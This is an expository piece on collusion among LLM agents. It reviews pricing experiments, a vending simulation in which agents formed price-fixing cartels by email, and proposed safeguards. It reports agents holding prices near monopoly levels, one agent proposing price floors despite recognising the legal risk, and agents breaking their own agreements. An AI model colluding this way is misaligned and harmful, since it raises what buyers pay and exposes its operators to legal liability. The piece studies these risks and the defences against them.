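The sellers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means selling only 3.75 tonnes each. If both cooperate, they earn 6.25 more between them and the buyers lose 21.9. The buyers pay 2.5 more for each of the 7.5 tonnes they still buy and lose another 3.1 on the tonnes they no longer buy. The sellers gain less than a third of what the buyers lose because they also sell less.

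The mechanisms that secured the data swap work just as well here. If the agents choose only between 3.75 and 5 tonnes, the threat of permanent defection keeps both at 3.75 when the chance of another day is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the data swap. A deposit of 4 that a seller forfeits if it offers more than 3.75 tonnes would also keep both at 3.75.

### Agents that learned to hold back

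The quantities come from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), in which two agents running on Gemini Pro played a repeated Cournot competition, a market game where firms choose quantities. The agents ran in separate sessions and could not talk to each other. In the paper's formula, the agents pay the price instead of receiving it, so the outsiders who lose are suppliers. The agents' payoffs are the same either way.

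Both agents began at a quantity of 5. In the second round, one cut its quantity to 4 while the other stayed at 5. The first then went down to 3.75, and the second had matched it by the fifth round. When the researchers forced one agent up to 5.625, the other went back to 5 in the same round. When they then forced the same agent down to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. In the last round of the game, with no future cooperation to protect, an agent played its most profitable quantity.

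Yao, Chen and Zhang call the outcome at 3.75 the social optimum, but they count only the agents' payoffs. If we also count the buyers in the seller version, the total value falls from 100 to 84.4.

In their second game, a network operator divides its capacity among users in proportion to their bids and charges them what they bid. Two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity and a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9. The operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2, so the agents together gain what the operator loses. In three trials, the agents lowered their bids and ended close to the best joint result.

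But the agents in this game were told in their prompt that lower bids would benefit every bidder, and were advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The trials therefore show that agents can carry out a collusive plan, but provide little evidence about whether they would think of one. When told only to seek the highest total payoff over many rounds, the agents changed their moves slowly and the result depended on their starting point. When told to seek the highest payoff in the current round, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. The only Cournot prompt printed in the paper contains no advice to cooperate, though the agents that reached 3.75 may have had a different prompt.

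### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

The evidence on prices is stronger. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents could not communicate, but each saw the other's past prices. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

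Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers compared. One prompt included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, and prices averaged 1.69. The other included a warning against actions that undermine profitability. Prices were even higher with that prompt, and profits were close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with the second prompt and GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

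In each period the agents wrote themselves a plan, sometimes with a warning against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points, replaced an agent's plan with such a warning and let the agent choose again. The warnings raised prices by 0.039, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Inserting a recommendation to undercut lowered them by almost the same amount. Fear of retaliation also sustains cooperation in a repeated data swap.

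A well-meaning merchant could easily miss all this. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead its user into collusion, it answered no.

Competitors may well use different models, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether that protects buyers. Four firms set prices for 200 periods, again without communication or any instruction to collude. Their agents ran on inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When all four agents were Claude, the firms captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The figure was 72 per cent with four Gemini agents and 24 per cent with four DeepSeek agents.

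Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest prices, became more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined. Only the market with one agent from each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

In the markets with four GPT agents, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left and the sellers earned less than they could have. Buyers did not benefit, even though the sellers captured none of the extra profit. These markets would look competitive under a measure based on sellers' profits.

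Collusion sometimes weakens when there are more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22 per cent above the competitive level with two patient LLM agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Collusion also failed when an LLM agent faced a simpler pricing algorithm that learned by trial and error, because the algorithm could not interpret the LLM agent's attempts to cooperate. But Lee's Claude and Gemini markets also had four sellers, so a regulator cannot rely on the number of firms alone.

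### Cartels by email

Agents that can talk to each other have explicitly agreed to fix prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs simulations in which models manage competing vending-machine businesses. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In a head-to-head test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails about coordination was more than twice as high.

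A later test put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same simulated street in San Francisco, where they could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed minimum prices or a division of the products anyway, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

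GPT-5.6 Sol's broken promise was good for customers. An enforceable contract would have held it to the minimum price.

### What agents should see of each other

Duclaux and colleagues found in simulations that more transparency between agents sustained more cooperation, and they treat what agents may observe about each other as something a designer can control. The designer's decision matters wherever agents are supposed to compete with or check one another, because agents that cover for each other undermine the check.

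A marketplace could base the choice on how the parties are related. It could let the agents of a buyer and a seller see each other's programs and sign binding contracts, since a buyer and a seller mostly need to trust each other. It could forbid this for two sellers of the same product, who are supposed to compete. The rule is harder to apply when two firms are both partners and rivals. The firms in the data swap might sell to the same customers, and if the datasets contained their planned prices, the swap itself could help them collude.

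Another option is for each seller to submit its program, instructions, contracts and transaction records to a regulator in confidence, without showing any of them to the rival. Attestation could show the regulator that the submitted program is the one in use. The regulator could also run the program in a simulated market, since reading it may not be enough. For example, neither of the prompts in Fish and colleagues' experiment looked like an instruction to collude.

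For code and contracts, this separation seems workable. Without access to each other's programs, sellers cannot use a program such as DupocBot to cooperate, and writing a price floor into a contract that the regulator must see is risky. But the separation cannot hide prices from rivals, because customers need to see them. The agents studied by Fish and colleagues and by Lee reached high prices using only their rivals' past prices and their own results. Secrecy between agents does not prevent this kind of collusion, though the regulator's access can help detect it.

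It is harder to keep information from agents when the public can see it, because agents can read whatever the public can. A regulator could publish only totals. In the groups that Yao, Chen and Zhang tested, agents that saw only the sum of everyone's actions failed to cooperate and behaved somewhat erratically. But when there are only two sellers, each can subtract its own quantity from the total to find the other's. Even in larger groups, publishing only totals may not prevent cooperation for long, because an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff, and better models may learn to use it.

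The regulator's decisions can also give sellers information that helps them raise prices. Suppose it certifies pricing programs that never start price wars, hoping to make markets more stable. A seller that sees its rival's certificate then knows the rival won't undercut it, so it can safely raise its own price. A certificate should therefore reveal as little as possible about how a program responds to competitors.

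### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The simplest safeguard is an instruction not to collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared such an instruction with outside enforcement in a Cournot market with two firms and several products. Agents in this market can collude by dividing the products between them, so that each faces less competition. They ran 90 simulations under each condition, pairing agents from the same developer and from different ones.

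Without any safeguard, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. In the third condition, a public document listed the rules, the penalties and how a firm could return to good standing. One program looked for evidence of coordination in the market's public results, and another applied the listed penalties and recorded them in a log that nobody could rewrite. Severe collusion fell to 5 of 90 runs (5.6 per cent). The system made collusion less profitable but did not directly change the agents' decisions.

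In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried three remedies in a two-firm market like that of Fish and colleagues, with agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the results with the prompt that had produced the higher prices.

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
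| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.582 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| An additional seller | 1.325 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

Under the damages scheme, the simulation multiplied a firm's accumulated overcharges in each period by a probability of detection, which rose with the average price, and deducted the result from the firm's profit. The agents never saw the formula, and their plans contained no clear sign that they knew about the regulator. They lowered their prices because high prices no longer raised their profits.

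The additional seller chose prices at random around the old competitive level. This remedy worked best, but somebody would have to run a real business to apply it. Garra also warns that prices below the competitive level may reflect too much pressure. The ranking is tentative because it rests on seven runs per remedy and a single model.

The results of both studies favour penalties over instructions, but both gave the enforcer an advantage that real authorities lack. Garra's regulator knew the exact competitive price because the researcher had written the demand formula. In a real market, prices also rise together when costs rise, so an automatic penalty could punish honest sellers. The enforcer must also be honest, since a corrupt one could protect a cartel it favours, much as the cheating host did in the simulated town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues.

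### Safeguards that remain proposals

Tewolde argues that evaluations should measure who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. *CoopEval* does not yet do this, so it would give a perfect score to two sellers that both held back from competing. Adding the buyers' payoffs would reveal the harm before a marketplace adopted the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues are still studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without also supporting collusion.

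Platform designers could learn of such results from Tewolde's mechanism cards. A card for binding contracts could include a warning, for example, that sellers had used them to fix prices. But the card would not help against harms that nobody had tested for, and a platform that profits from its sellers' high prices has little reason to publish one.

Contracts could also protect outsiders. For example, a clause might forbid any payment or penalty that depends on the price or quantity a party offers to other customers. The clause would rule out the sellers' deposit of 4, and software that requires a proof for every action could enforce it. The sellers would not add this clause themselves, so a platform or a law would have to require it in every contract. It still would not affect agents that collude without a contract, as most of the pricing agents did.

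The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for a broader set of measures: standard identifiers for agents, registries of models, evaluations of how agents interact, continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

Identifiers and registries could help an investigator find out who is responsible for an agent and whether apparently independent sellers share an operator or a model. The vending agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms, which would make a real investigation much harder. But public identifiers could also help a cartel, because members that recognised each other over time could reward loyal partners and punish those that cut prices. Restricting the full registry to investigators would reduce this risk, although buyers and sellers who rely on reputation would still need some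 lasting identifier.

Continuous monitoring could detect patterns that no single transaction reveals, such as rivals gradually ceasing to sell the same products. The memo also proposes automatic containment, because agents can act faster than people can respond. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale with their enforcement system, in a market where they knew what kind of collusion to look for. Nobody has tested the identifiers and registries against colluding LLM agents in comparable experiments.

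Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the harm. A buyer who pays slightly too much may not notice without a competitive price for comparison, much like the people in Anthropic's market who did not notice that a weaker model had represented them. Reports from buyers are therefore more likely to reveal cartels that leave messages behind than agents that raise prices without communicating.

Liability would give firms a reason to test their pricing agents before using them, but the law would have to decide which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high, while the other models charged slightly less and took some of its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. If the law fined only the firm whose agent kept prices high, the firms using DeepSeek and Claude would not be fined, although they profited most from those prices.
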